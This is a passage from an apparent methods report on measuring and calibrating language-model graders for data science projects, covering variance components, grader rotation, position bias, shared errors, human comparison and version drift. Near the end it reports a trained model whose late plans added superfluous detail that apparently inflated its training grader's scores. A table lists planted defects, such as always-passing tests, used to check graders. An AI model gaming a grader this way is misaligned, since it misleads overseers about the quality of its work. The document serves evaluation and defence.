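Researchers often calculate confidence intervals by resampling only the tasks, which leaves out disagreement between graders. Anand found that this makes the margin of error 1.3 to 2.8 times too small. In the worked case, resampling only the five projects would give a minimum detectable difference of about 4.4 points instead of 7.0.

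The formulas also assume that averaging several graders divides the variance from their disagreement by the number of graders. Anand checked this by combining graders into groups of two or three and estimating the variance components again. The system-by-grader variance was between .93 and 1.11 times the predicted value. This supports the assumption for Anand's panel, but averaging can't remove errors that all the graders share.

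### Systems of similar quality

When Anand kept only the ten current frontier models, the share of score variance due to differences between systems fell from 16.6 to 1.9 per cent on the screened tasks, a far larger drop than on MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 19.2 to 15.7 per cent. Neighbouring systems in the top ten typically differed by about 0.01 points, and a single grader would put them in the wrong order 45 to 49 per cent of the time. Three graders barely improved this.

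In the worked case, suppose the true variance between the leading systems is 4 instead of 35. The ceiling on the coefficient with one grader falls from .90 to 4/8, or .50. Even twenty projects and three graders give a coefficient of only .68. The minimum detectable difference stays at 3.8 points because the error hasn't changed.

The published top three may be even closer than that. Their averages of 38, 37 and 35 have a variance of 2.3, while the variance expected from measurement error alone is about 6.5. Without more evidence, a reader should treat them as a tie.

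### Reference answers and a benchmark's own protocol

Changing how graders score can help more than adding graders. Anand rescored MT-Bench using the benchmark's own prompt template, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the systems, tasks and graders common to both sets of scores, the share of variance due to systems rose from 4.8 to 8.4 per cent. The highest coefficient attainable with one grader rose from .623 to .798, and the number of graders needed for a coefficient of .8 with 30 tasks fell from 18 to 3.

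The minimum detectable difference improved much less, from 0.61 to 0.56 points after conversion to the 0–5 scale. Most of the gain in reliability therefore came from wider gaps between the systems' scores rather than from smaller errors. Wider gaps are still useful because a given difference in quality produces a larger difference in points. Anand changed the template, scale and reference answers together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Graders in Lin's exam experiment agreed less without the official answers, which suggests that the reference answers mattered.

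A team that assigns the datasets could prepare something similar for data science, such as checked summary statistics and a list of known problems in each dataset. This would be difficult if each system chose its own data.

### Pairwise comparison

A grader can also read two pieces of work and choose the better one. Anand tested this by having four graders compare 12 systems' answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 tasks. The graders judged every pair twice in each order. For the 11 systems with complete data, the ceiling for one grader was .986 (interval .934 to 1.000). Without the models from 2023, the ceiling was between .954 and .974.

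This seems to conflict with Messing's ideology experiment, in which forced choices increased disagreement between graders. But Messing measured individual pairs of responses, while Anand measured each system's win rate over many tasks. Disagreements about individual pairs largely cancel out in a win rate, as long as they don't consistently favour one system.

Pairwise comparison is biased towards the answer shown first. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct it. A team should therefore run each comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

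Small gaps between systems can be undetectable even when the coefficient has a high ceiling. With both orders and one grader, the minimum detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points for 30 tasks and 10.1 for 500. Anand's components imply that it would stay above 9 points even with unlimited tasks. The coefficient is high largely because the systems' win rates ranged from 10 to 87 per cent.

Forcing a grader to pick a winner can also make a near-tie look decisive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models each scored two sets of answers, and the average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The same models still picked winners when they had to, and their choices often changed on repetition, including where the scores were nearly equal.

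Pairwise comparison may have limited benefit for whole academic papers, which are closer to data science projects. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) compared both methods with human scores. Pairwise comparison did better because of where it placed papers on the scale, not because it ranked them more accurately, and its advantage disappeared after recalibration.

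Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that language models tend to choose score options in certain positions in the rubric, and that the order of the criteria also changes the scores. Using a few random orderings of the options reduced the error for most models. Since a crossed design gives every system the same rubric, much of this effect should cancel in comparisons between systems, but it could still affect whether a project reaches a pass mark.

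Rubric scoring still seems best for the main study because it shows where a project lost points and allows a pass mark. Pairwise comparison could then be a second test for two or three systems whose totals are close. Each comparison call would have to include two whole projects, preferably on the same dataset.

### Rotating graders across projects

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) propose rotating through a panel of graders, giving each output to only one of them, so that every grader marks an equal share. This takes no more gradings than using a single grader throughout.

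The proof starts by defining each grader's offset as the difference between its average score and the panel's average score for a system. These offsets add up to zero, so they cancel in the system's average if every grader marks equally often, even though no output has more than one grade.

The remaining question is how rotation compares with other uses of the same gradings. Suppose there are K graders and B gradings for one task, where B is a multiple of K. Write σ²(a) for the variation between a system's attempts at the task, σ²(g) for the variance of the offsets, and σ²(e) for everything else. The error variances are

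(K × σ²(a) + σ²(e)) / B  (all graders mark each attempt)

(σ²(a) + σ²(g) + σ²(e)) / B  (a random grader marks each attempt)

(σ²(a) + σ²(e)) / B  (rotation)

With K graders and a budget of B gradings per task, having every grader mark each attempt cancels out differences in grader severity but covers only B/K attempts. Assigning one grader to each attempt at random covers B attempts, but by chance some graders get more of them than others. Having the graders take turns avoids both problems. If B isn't a multiple of K, the rotation can continue into the next task, leaving a negligible imbalance. The tasks need to be in random order, or one grader might get all the mathematics tasks.

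Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench with five models that served as both systems and graders. They repeatedly drew subsets of the scores and checked how often the top system differed from the full panel's choice:

| Allocation | Top system differs, 5 gradings per task | Top system differs, 50 gradings per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single grader | 51% | about 50% |
| Random grader for each response | 33% | 6.7% |
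| All five graders | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

The single grader did not improve because of the ceiling. On a second benchmark of simulated mental health conversations, all three methods that used several graders found the panel's winner every time with five gradings per task. The choice between these methods therefore matters less when systems are further apart or their responses vary less.

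Rotation can only reproduce the panel's average, so it keeps any preferences that the average contains. On MT-Bench, the full panel, which included both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, put Gemini .03 points ahead of GPT-5.2. The other three graders put Gemini ahead by .16 on average, but GPT-5.2 scored its own answers .47 higher than Gemini's. A perfect rotation would give the same .03 gap as the full panel. Gaps this small may be partly noise, but they show how a grader that favours one system can change the result.

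For a claim about graders beyond the panel, the error variance with rotation is

σ²(δ) = (σ²(p:s) + σ²(pg:s) + σ²(r)) / n(p) + σ²(sg) / n(g)

When graders rotate across projects, the system-by-grader term is the same as in a fully crossed design. In the worked case, rotating three graders across six projects takes 6 gradings per system and gives a minimum detectable difference of 5.2 points. Having all three graders mark every project takes 18 gradings per system and gives 4.9 points. A single grader marking all six projects gives 6.9 points.

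### How quickly the returns diminish

Messing compared 360 possible designs for the safety benchmark described earlier. The starting point was 141 responses, one prompt and one grader. Using three prompts and three graders took nine times as many calls and reduced the standard error by 49 per cent. The reduction would have been 67 per cent if every call had contributed independent error. The largest design, with five prompts, three graders and eight runs, used 120 times as many calls as the starting point and reduced the standard error by only a further 5 per cent.

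In Messing's study, using fewer responses and a wider range of graders would reduce the standard error by 9 per cent at the original cost. Messing was estimating the average safety rating, so differences in graders' severity count as error, which they would not in a crossed comparison of systems.

The simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* give a similar ordering. Five runs of one configuration raise the generalisability coefficient from .74 to .78. Three calls, one to each of three models, raise it to .87. Four calls raise it to .84 with four prompts and one model, and to .88 with two prompts for each of two models.

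Anand calculated the best split for a fixed number of calls per system on MT-Bench:

| Calls | Tasks | Graders | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| 360 | 60 | 6 | 1 |
| 1,080 | 108 | 10 | 1 |

One run was best at every budget, and the best number of graders grew with the budget. These results count only the cost of calls to the graders. Producing the projects also costs money, which favours somewhat fewer projects and more gradings of each.

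### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team can spend $10 per system, with assumed prices of 68 cents per project and 10 cents per grading, the averages in Alexander's follow-up study with seven graders. With the components from the worked case, its options include:

| Design | Projects per system | Cost per system | MDD in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, three runs | 10 | $9.80 | 6.3 |
| One grader, one run | 12 | $9.36 | 6.2 |
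| Three graders on every project | 10 | $9.80 | 4.3 |
| Six graders on every project | 7 | $8.96 | 4.1 |
| Six graders in rotation | 12 | $9.36 | 3.7 |

Rotation does best because it combines many projects with many graders. This result assumes a system-by-grader component of 4, but rotation also does best if the true value is 2 or 8. At 2, its minimum detectable difference is 3.3 points, compared with 4.9 for one grader and one run. At 8, the figures are 4.3 and 8.4.

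Rotation has two disadvantages. Each project gets only one opinion, so it's unsuitable if the marks of individual projects matter. It also provides less information about why graders disagree, so the team needs some crossed data first. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Decide how large a difference between systems would affect the choice of system, and which graders would be acceptable.
2. Run a small crossed pilot with at least two runs, such as the 48-project design described earlier, and estimate the components. In Messing's simulations, pilots correctly identified the most useful change to the design every time under the default assumptions.
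3. Improve the scoring before buying more of it. Assign the same datasets to every system, and give the graders reference results where possible.
4. Calculate the minimum detectable difference for several designs that fit the budget, including the cost of producing projects. Repeat the calculation with the system-by-grader component halved and doubled, because the pilot will estimate it imprecisely.
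5. Use one run in the main study unless the pilot shows unusually large run variance. Add graders while σ²(sg)/n(g) is the largest source of error, and projects when σ²(p:s)/n(p) is larger.
6. If graders rotate, give each one the same share of every system's projects. With 12 projects and six graders, for example, one grader could mark every system's first and seventh projects. Otherwise severity will affect the ranking.
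7. If the graders differ greatly in price or consistency, consider an unequal split. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) studies how to learn each grader's noise during scoring and direct the remaining calls accordingly. A cheap and consistent grader may still prefer one company's systems, so it shouldn't receive all the calls.
8. If no affordable design can detect the difference chosen in the first step, either report the systems as tied or compare the closest ones directly in both orders.

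## Checking the grader against people and known answers

A set of graders can agree closely, repeat their own scores and still be wrong. In the earlier example of graders that all overrate a confident discussion section, the shared error becomes part of the project's universe score. We can split the project effect into two parts:

ν(p) = q(p) + b(p)

Here q is the project's correct score relative to the average, and b is the error that all graders share. If the two are uncorrelated, σ²(p) = σ²(q) + σ²(b), and both parts count as signal in the generalisability coefficient.

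Suppose σ²(q) is 30, σ²(b) is 6, and a single grader's own disagreement and noise add another 6. One grader then has a generalisability coefficient of 36/42, or .86, and its scores correlate √(30/42), or .85, with the correct scores. Ten graders raise the coefficient to .98 but the correlation only to .91, and adding more graders doesn't raise it further at this precision. A shared error of the same size on every project, such as four points too few, changes only μ, so it doesn't appear in any variance component. The coefficient measures reliability, which is how consistent the scores would be across graders. To check validity, which is whether the scores reflect the intended quality, the team needs evidence from outside the panel.

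### Graders that fail on the same cases

*Nine models, 1,000 cases.* *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine graders with reference labels. All nine were wrong on 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two graders' errors was .39, so the panel was worth about

9 / (1 + 8 × .39) = 2.2

independent graders. The denominator is the same factor that increases the error in a rubric total when errors on separate items are correlated.

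*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten open-weight models, which together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent graders, even when all ten agreed. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. This is compatible with Anand's finding that models from different families disagree more than models from the same family, because two graders can differ on many scores and still share their worst mistakes.

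Some of these errors may be mistakes in the labels, since a wrong label makes every accurate grader look wrong at once. In a test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, randomly changing between 1 and 10 per cent of the labels moved the average error correlation only from .208 to .226. But real labelling mistakes probably cluster on hard cases, so the test doesn't rule this explanation out.

Rao and Callison-Burch checked whether two different kinds of grader make the same errors. Alongside three language models, they tested two classifiers that choose among the permitted scores without writing any text. The language models repeated 96 per cent of the 84 wrong scores in which the first classifier, Jev, was most confident, compared with the 50 per cent expected if errors were independent. For the second classifier, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. Taking the median of several graders'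 scores was never significantly more accurate than using the best single grader.

Part of the shared error could come from reasonable interpretations of an incomplete rubric. Where several people had scored the material, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The graders also worked from rewritten rubrics, which may have left out conventions that the people followed. If so, the scores would still be wrong for a team that wants its own standards applied, but the team could fix them by improving the rubric.

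### Coefficients that describe the answers

With only one grader, a reliability coefficient may contain almost no information about the grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Louis Yiven Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short answers to science questions against checklists of ten yes-or-no items. Zhu assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Each answer contained a random selection of the ten required statements, and Zhu replaced about two thirds of the missing statements with sentences on the same subtopic that made different claims.

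Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.7 per cent of those verdicts were wrong. It accepted 10.4 per cent of the statements that were missing from the answers but rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present.

Zhu then calculated KR-20, the version of Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / s²)

In the KR-20 formula, K is the number of checklist items, p is the share of answers that pass an item, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was .522 for the grader's verdicts and .523 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would have received almost the same figure, so .52 is not evidence of a poor grader. KR-20 has no term for graders and measures whether answers that contain one required statement tend to contain the others, which depended mostly on how Zhu had built the answers.

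In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.7 per cent, KR-20 was .01 when all answers were equally likely to contain a statement and .68 when that likelihood varied widely between answers. Two graders with error rates of 10 and 20 per cent had almost the same coefficient (.451 and .457) because the less accurate one marked a more varied set of answers.

The close match between .522 and .523 was partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about .47, but Haiku 4.5's errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which raised it again. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two coefficients runs from −.07 to .07, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

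Zhu also tested the dependability index, a version of the dependability coefficient for a pass mark λ:

Φ(λ) = (σ²(p) + (μ − λ)²) / (σ²(p) + (μ − λ)² + σ²(Δ))

The index lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the average score moves away from the pass mark, so it is easy to mistake for the chance of a correct pass-or-fail decision.

| Pass mark out of 10 | Correct decisions | Index, grader's verdicts | Index, correct verdicts |
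|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | .74 | .68 |
| 5 | 92.8% | .60 | .54 |
| 6 | 90.0% | .52 | .54 |
| 7 | 91.7% | .61 | .67 |

A perfect grader would make every decision correctly and still have an index between .54 and .68, because the index compares squared distances from the pass mark and counts the choice of checklist items as error. At the two lower pass marks, Haiku 4.5 has a higher index than a perfect grader because its leniency moves the average score further from the pass mark. A third statistic, Livingston–Lewis classification accuracy, is a probability, unlike the index. But it concerns whether an answer would pass on a different sample of checklist items, and a perfect grader would get only .75 to .85.

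Zhu addresses this by calculating every coefficient twice, once from the grader's scores and once from the correct scores for the same material. If the two values are close, the coefficient mostly describes the material. If they differ, the gap may reflect the grader's errors, but neither result measures accuracy, because clustered errors can raise a coefficient and scattered errors can lower it. To measure accuracy, the team needs the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each rubric item. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those lines might have removed over a quarter of the errors.

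The experiment used one model and one prompt, and its answers were much simpler than a data science project. The argument about what the formulas contain doesn't depend on those details. It also applies to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tests a grader with typing errors, line breaks and synonyms in its prompt, and compares it with people only if it passes. The paper takes a reliability below .7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to grade. Zhu objects that measured reliability also depends on how much the samples differ in quality. Testing consistency first can save human effort, but a fixed threshold could reject an accurate grader because the test projects were too alike.

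### Collecting human marks

At least two people should mark each project without seeing each other's scores or the grader's. They can then discuss their differences and agree on a mark, but the team should keep the original marks. Hughes and Alexander's published benchmark doesn't include them. The markers need the same rubric, files and record of the code run as the grader, or their scores may differ from the grader's only because they saw different evidence. Before anyone adjusts a prompt, the team should set aside a random group of projects and not use them until the final check.

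People make errors too, and those errors enter any comparison with the grader. If each person's marks have an error variance of h, and m people mark every project independently, then

grader's error variance = variance of (grader − human average) − h/m

The team can estimate h as half the variance of the differences between two people's marks. Suppose that variance is 16 points squared, so h is 8, and the differences between the grader's marks and the two people's average also have a variance of 16. Error in the human average accounts for 8/2 = 4 of that, which leaves 12 for the grader. The grader's typical error is then about 3.5 points, compared with 2.8 for one person. This method can't detect mistakes that both people make, because those mistakes are part of the human average and don't contribute to h.

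The grader's severity is the average difference between its scores and people's scores, and the team should report it separately. In this example, the 95 per cent interval for severity would be about ±2.9 points with 10 projects and ±1.5 with 30.

Sunkavalli used a simpler standard, comparing each model's typical distance from human marks with the typical distance between two trained raters. On one of four sets of English essays, the best model was slightly closer to the human marks than the raters were to each other (2.63 points against 2.74). It was further away on the other three, including one where the distances were 3.54 and 1.88 points.

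Comparing the grader with people on each rubric item is also worthwhile, because a grader that is too strict on tests and too lenient on discussion can still give accurate totals. For items worth several points, the team can report the average difference between the grader's scores and people's scores, and the typical size of the error, alongside the same figures for one person compared with another. For yes-or-no items, the team needs to report the share of failing projects that the grader passes and the share of passing projects that it fails. If nearly every project passes an item, the team will have to find or create some that fail it to estimate the first rate.

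### People as graders or as the standard

A team could include people and models in the same universe of graders, making differences between the two groups part of the grader variance. The universe score would then depend on the mix, and with two people and ten models it would mostly reflect the models' scores. Alternatively, the team could make qualified people the standard. Any lasting difference between the grader's scores and those people's average score would then be bias, which adding more models won't reliably remove.

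The second approach suits most of a data science rubric better. The rubric is an attempt to write down what its authors value, so if experienced markers find a discussion shallow, six language models agreeing that it deserves full marks is only weak evidence that the markers are wrong.

Not all people make a good standard, though. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2026) tested five automated grading methods on four benchmarks that experts had marked. In several cases, a model with a single rubric matched or exceeded the accuracy of non-expert people, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Those non-experts are better treated as another sample of graders than as the standard. Splitting up the criteria did consistently worse than using the single rubric, so a team that scores items separately to limit halo effects should check that it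 hasn't lost accuracy.

Experts can also depart from a rubric. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, machine learning experts generally counted a rubric item as met if the research plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The Thai bar examiners described earlier interpreted one marking rule in two ways, and averaging their marks would have given a mark that none of them chose. When people interpret a rule differently, the team should settle its meaning before measuring anyone's accuracy.

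Some rubric items are matters of fact, such as whether the code runs or whether a number in the paper matches the output. An expert who misses a mismatch is wrong, so neither people nor models should have the final say on these items.

### How closely graders match people

Few studies compare graders with people one rubric item at a time, and studies that sound similar often measure different things. The most recent data science study, *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks* (Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI system that had to turn a business request into a machine learning goal and find the right datasets.

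| Study | What people and graders scored | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *ResearchRubrics* | Single rubric items, two levels | Macro F1 of .72 to .76 |
| *ResearchRubrics* | Single rubric items, three levels | Macro F1 of .53 to .57 |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | Research plans, one result per sample | Kappa of .30 |
| *DSAEval* | Overall quality of data science work | Correlation of .87 |
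| Tamhane and colleagues | Pass or fail for a whole response | Matthews correlation of .43 |

Only *ResearchRubrics* measures agreement on single items. It uses macro F1, which combines the rates of missed and mistaken verdicts for each level, then averages over the levels. Guessing would score about .50 with two equally common levels and .33 with three. By that rough standard, the graders' scores were almost half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement with two levels, and about a third of the way with three. The two-level scale therefore seems to improve agreement by more than chance alone would.

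The wording of the items also affected agreement. Adding short examples raised it by 1 to 3 percentage points, while having a language model expand the items lowered it by about 20 points. A team that uses a model to revise its rubric should repeat the comparison with people afterwards.

The kappa in the research-plan study removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

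Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's 70 per cent of the time. If the graders did so equally often, they would agree with the experts by chance on .7² + .3² = 58 per cent of samples. A kappa of .30 would then mean raw agreement of about 70 per cent, only 12 points above chance.

*DSAEval*'s correlation of .87 is probably too high. The three doctoral candidates marked only Gemini 3 Pro's work, and the researchers had already used the same marks to choose the two graders. Language models, including GPT-5, wrote the reference answers. Automatic checks and expert reviewers rejected about three quarters of the draft problems, but GPT-5.1, one of the graders, could still share a mistake that GPT-5 left in an answer.

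Tamhane and colleagues tested their grader using either code output or written instructions as the reference answer, and also with no reference. On 53 cases, the Matthews correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts' (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was .43 with the code output, .33 with the instructions and −.38 with no reference. They describe the .43 as a 29 per cent improvement on the .33.

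We calculate from the published precision and recall that the grader agreed with the experts on 34 cases when it had the code, 33 when it had the written instructions and 17 when it had no reference. The 29 per cent improvement therefore comes from one extra agreement and could easily be chance, but the benefit of having some reference answer is much clearer. If a pass is the positive outcome, as is usual, the grader with the code also passed 19 of the 28 responses that the experts failed, a leniency that is not visible in the raw agreement of 64 per cent.

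Raw agreement can also favour a grader that gives every answer the same score. On one set of chatbot answers in Rao and Callison-Burch's data, such a grader would have matched 60 per cent of the human labels, while the three language models matched between 39 and 55 per cent. A report on the grader should therefore include the agreement from always giving the most common score, along with the agreement between people.

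### Checks with known answers

The team can establish the correct score for some parts of a project without asking anyone's opinion. The easiest check is to rerun the code in a clean environment and compare the regenerated tables with those in the paper. If a project fails to run but gets full marks for a reproducible workflow, the grader has made an error. Alexander's pipeline already gives the grader a record of the run, so there the team can check whether the scores follow from that record.

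If the team assigns the datasets, it can also write code that calculates the main quantities, such as the number of usable rows or the average of an important variable. Rerunning that code at grading time keeps the reference answers current when a publisher revises its data. Tamhane and colleagues designed their method for this purpose, but in the one case they describe in full, the code only returned a stored specification. Their comparison with experts is therefore weak evidence for recalculated answers.

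That case shows how a rubric can reward a wrong analysis. The AI system chose the wrong datasets and the wrong definition of default risk for credit card accounts, and only about 5 of its 14 claims matched the reference. On scales from 0 to 9, the grader gave it 2.1 for accuracy, 8.5 for tone and 8.0 for clarity, with an overall score of 5.1.

The team can also plant a defect in a sound project:

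| Planted defect | Rubric item that should lose points |
|---|---|
| Remove a required package, so that the code fails | Reproducible workflow |
| Replace the tests with ones that always pass | Tests |
| Describe a variable that isn't in the dataset | Data |
| Cite a paper that doesn't exist | References |
| Reverse the sign of the main result | Results or discussion |

The altered copies from the halo experiment can also be used to measure how often the grader notices the fault. On Hughes and Alexander's rubric, the last defect might not lower the score even with a perfect grader, because no item is devoted to correct results. The unchanged score would then be due to a gap in the rubric.

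The team needs a fair number of copies of each kind of defect, because a grader that catches all 20 copies could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 per cent. The team should also mix in unaltered projects to measure false alarms. Finally, it should count the defects that every grader misses. If six graders each missed 20 per cent of defects independently, all six would miss the same defect only about 6 times in 100,000, so even one such miss would point to a shared blind spot. A variance decomposition of the graders' scores cannot detect this.

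The defects need to be hard enough to spot that graders make some errors. On an earlier version of Zhu's answers, graders' scores correlated .99 to 1.00 with the correct scores, which left no errors to study. Planted defects are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so the detection rate likely overestimates how often graders would catch natural defects. Tamhane and colleagues made their task harder with decoy datasets, including one labelled as covering six months that held only two weeks of data. A similar decoy among the assigned datasets would produce realistic errors with a known cause.

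Grading an empty project tests the bottom of the scale, as Lin's exam study did with empty answer sheets. The project should score close to zero, although on Hughes and Alexander's rubric a blank paper could earn the point for avoiding banned words. A project with all the right headings but no content is a harder version of the same test.

### Severity and calibration

Comparing models with one another shows which is stricter, but only an outside reference can show whether they are all too strict. Eleven of Sunkavalli's twelve models marked the Brazilian essays 23 to 189 points out of 1,000 lower than people had, and the twelfth marked them 30 points higher. The human marks came from essay-correction websites with no record of who gave them, so they are a rough reference.

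The result is clearer for the English essays, which each had two trained raters. All eleven models tested were stricter than the raters on all four essay sets, by an average of 19 per cent of the scale, while the two raters differed by about 1 per cent. A variance decomposition of the models' scores would include the spread between the models but not the average gap between the models and the raters.

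Correlations also do not measure severity. On the Brazilian essays, all twelve models' marks correlated with the human marks at between .47 and .56, despite the 219-point gap in severity described earlier.

A team can correct a grader's severity by having people mark some of the work, calculating the grader's average difference from their marks, and subtracting it from later scores. Sunkavalli tried this along with linear equating, which also matches the spread of the scores, and equipercentile equating, which matches the whole distribution. Sunkavalli tried all three after the planned analysis and treats the results as exploratory.

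| Correction | Human-marked essays | Typical error on other essays, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough to get most of the improvement that subtracting an average can give. The remaining error consists of disagreement about particular essays and mistakes in the human marks, which no fixed correction can remove. Equipercentile equating did worse than the simpler methods because it fitted chance patterns in the 100 essays.

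The correction matters most when a pass mark is applied. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all essays passed under human marking but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. Calibration with 100 essays reduced these wrong fails to 10 per cent of all essays but raised wrong passes from 1 to 16 per cent. Over a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, so Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve models should make pass/fail decisions unassisted.

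A grader's severity can also vary with the quality of the work. On the Brazilian essays, the models were on average 62 points too generous to the weakest fifth and 216 points too harsh on the strongest. Some of this is an artefact, because chance raised some of the highest human marks. To check for this in the English essays, Sunkavalli grouped them by one rater's marks and measured severity against the other's. The pattern held on two sets of essays, disappeared on a third and reversed on the fourth. Calibration projects should therefore cover the scores at which decisions are made. A correction based only on student projects may not suit AI projects near the top of the scale.

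A correction also does not carry over to a different rubric. When Sunkavalli replaced the five separate scores with one overall mark for the same essays, some models became much stricter and others more lenient, by up to about 0.8 standard deviations of the human marks.

### New versions of the grader

A new version of a model can undo the calibration. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays:

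| Change of model | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so the earlier shift would not have helped predict the later one. A team that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between grading two groups of equally good essays would have seen a false decline of .74 standard deviations. Calibrating each version on 100 human-marked essays removed the decline on average, but any one correction could be off by about 13 points either way.

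To detect such shifts, the team can keep a fixed set of projects and have each new version score them. The differences in quality between projects cancel out, because every project serves as its own comparison. If the change in score has a standard deviation of s across m projects, the smallest average shift with an 80 per cent chance of detection is roughly

2.8 × s / √m

On the 45-point scale, with an s of 2 points, 20 projects would be enough to detect a shift of about 1.3 points, and 31 would be enough to detect a shift of 1 point. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86 per cent of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift reliably took about 100 essays.

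The team should score this set several times while the old version is still available, because providers can withdraw a model at short notice. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study. The saved scores can be compared with the replacement's even if the old model is no longer running. The team should also score a few of the projects regularly while the model name stays the same, in case the provider changes the model behind it.

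A change that matters for a leaderboard may not show up in the average alone. If a new version marks one AI system's projects two points higher and another's two points lower, the average stays the same. The fixed set should therefore include projects from every system, and the team should check the change for each system and each rubric item.

### When to repeat the G study

If every score on the fixed set moves by about the same amount, a new calibration is enough. The team needs a new G study if the changes differ between projects or systems, because the new version then disagrees with the other graders in different ways. The team also needs one after a substantial change to the prompt or rubric, or when a new group of AI systems produces projects that are much closer to one another in quality or of a different kind.

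Checking the grader is especially important when its scores are used to train an AI system, because training rewards whatever the grader overrates. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* trained a language model to write better research plans, with a copy of the original model as the grader. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of Claude Sonnet 4, which was not used in training. Plans from late in training contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the training grader. The paper's main results use the model from step 100.

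The two graders also disagreed about whether the plans made efficient use of money and effort. The training grader's efficiency scores improved, while Sonnet 4's got worse. The experts' judgements fit Sonnet 4's scores better, since they judged the trained model's plan more feasible only 36 per cent of the time, even though they preferred it overall.

Variance components estimated before training describe projects that nobody had optimised for the grader. Training can increase the system-by-grader interaction, which a new G study would detect if it included graders not used in training. If those graders share the training grader's weakness, the extra error goes into b(p) and looks like an improvement in quality. The team therefore also needs new human marks and new planted defects, both kept out of the training data. A milder version of this problem can arise when a system revises its project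 using the grader's comments, so a different grader should mark the final version.
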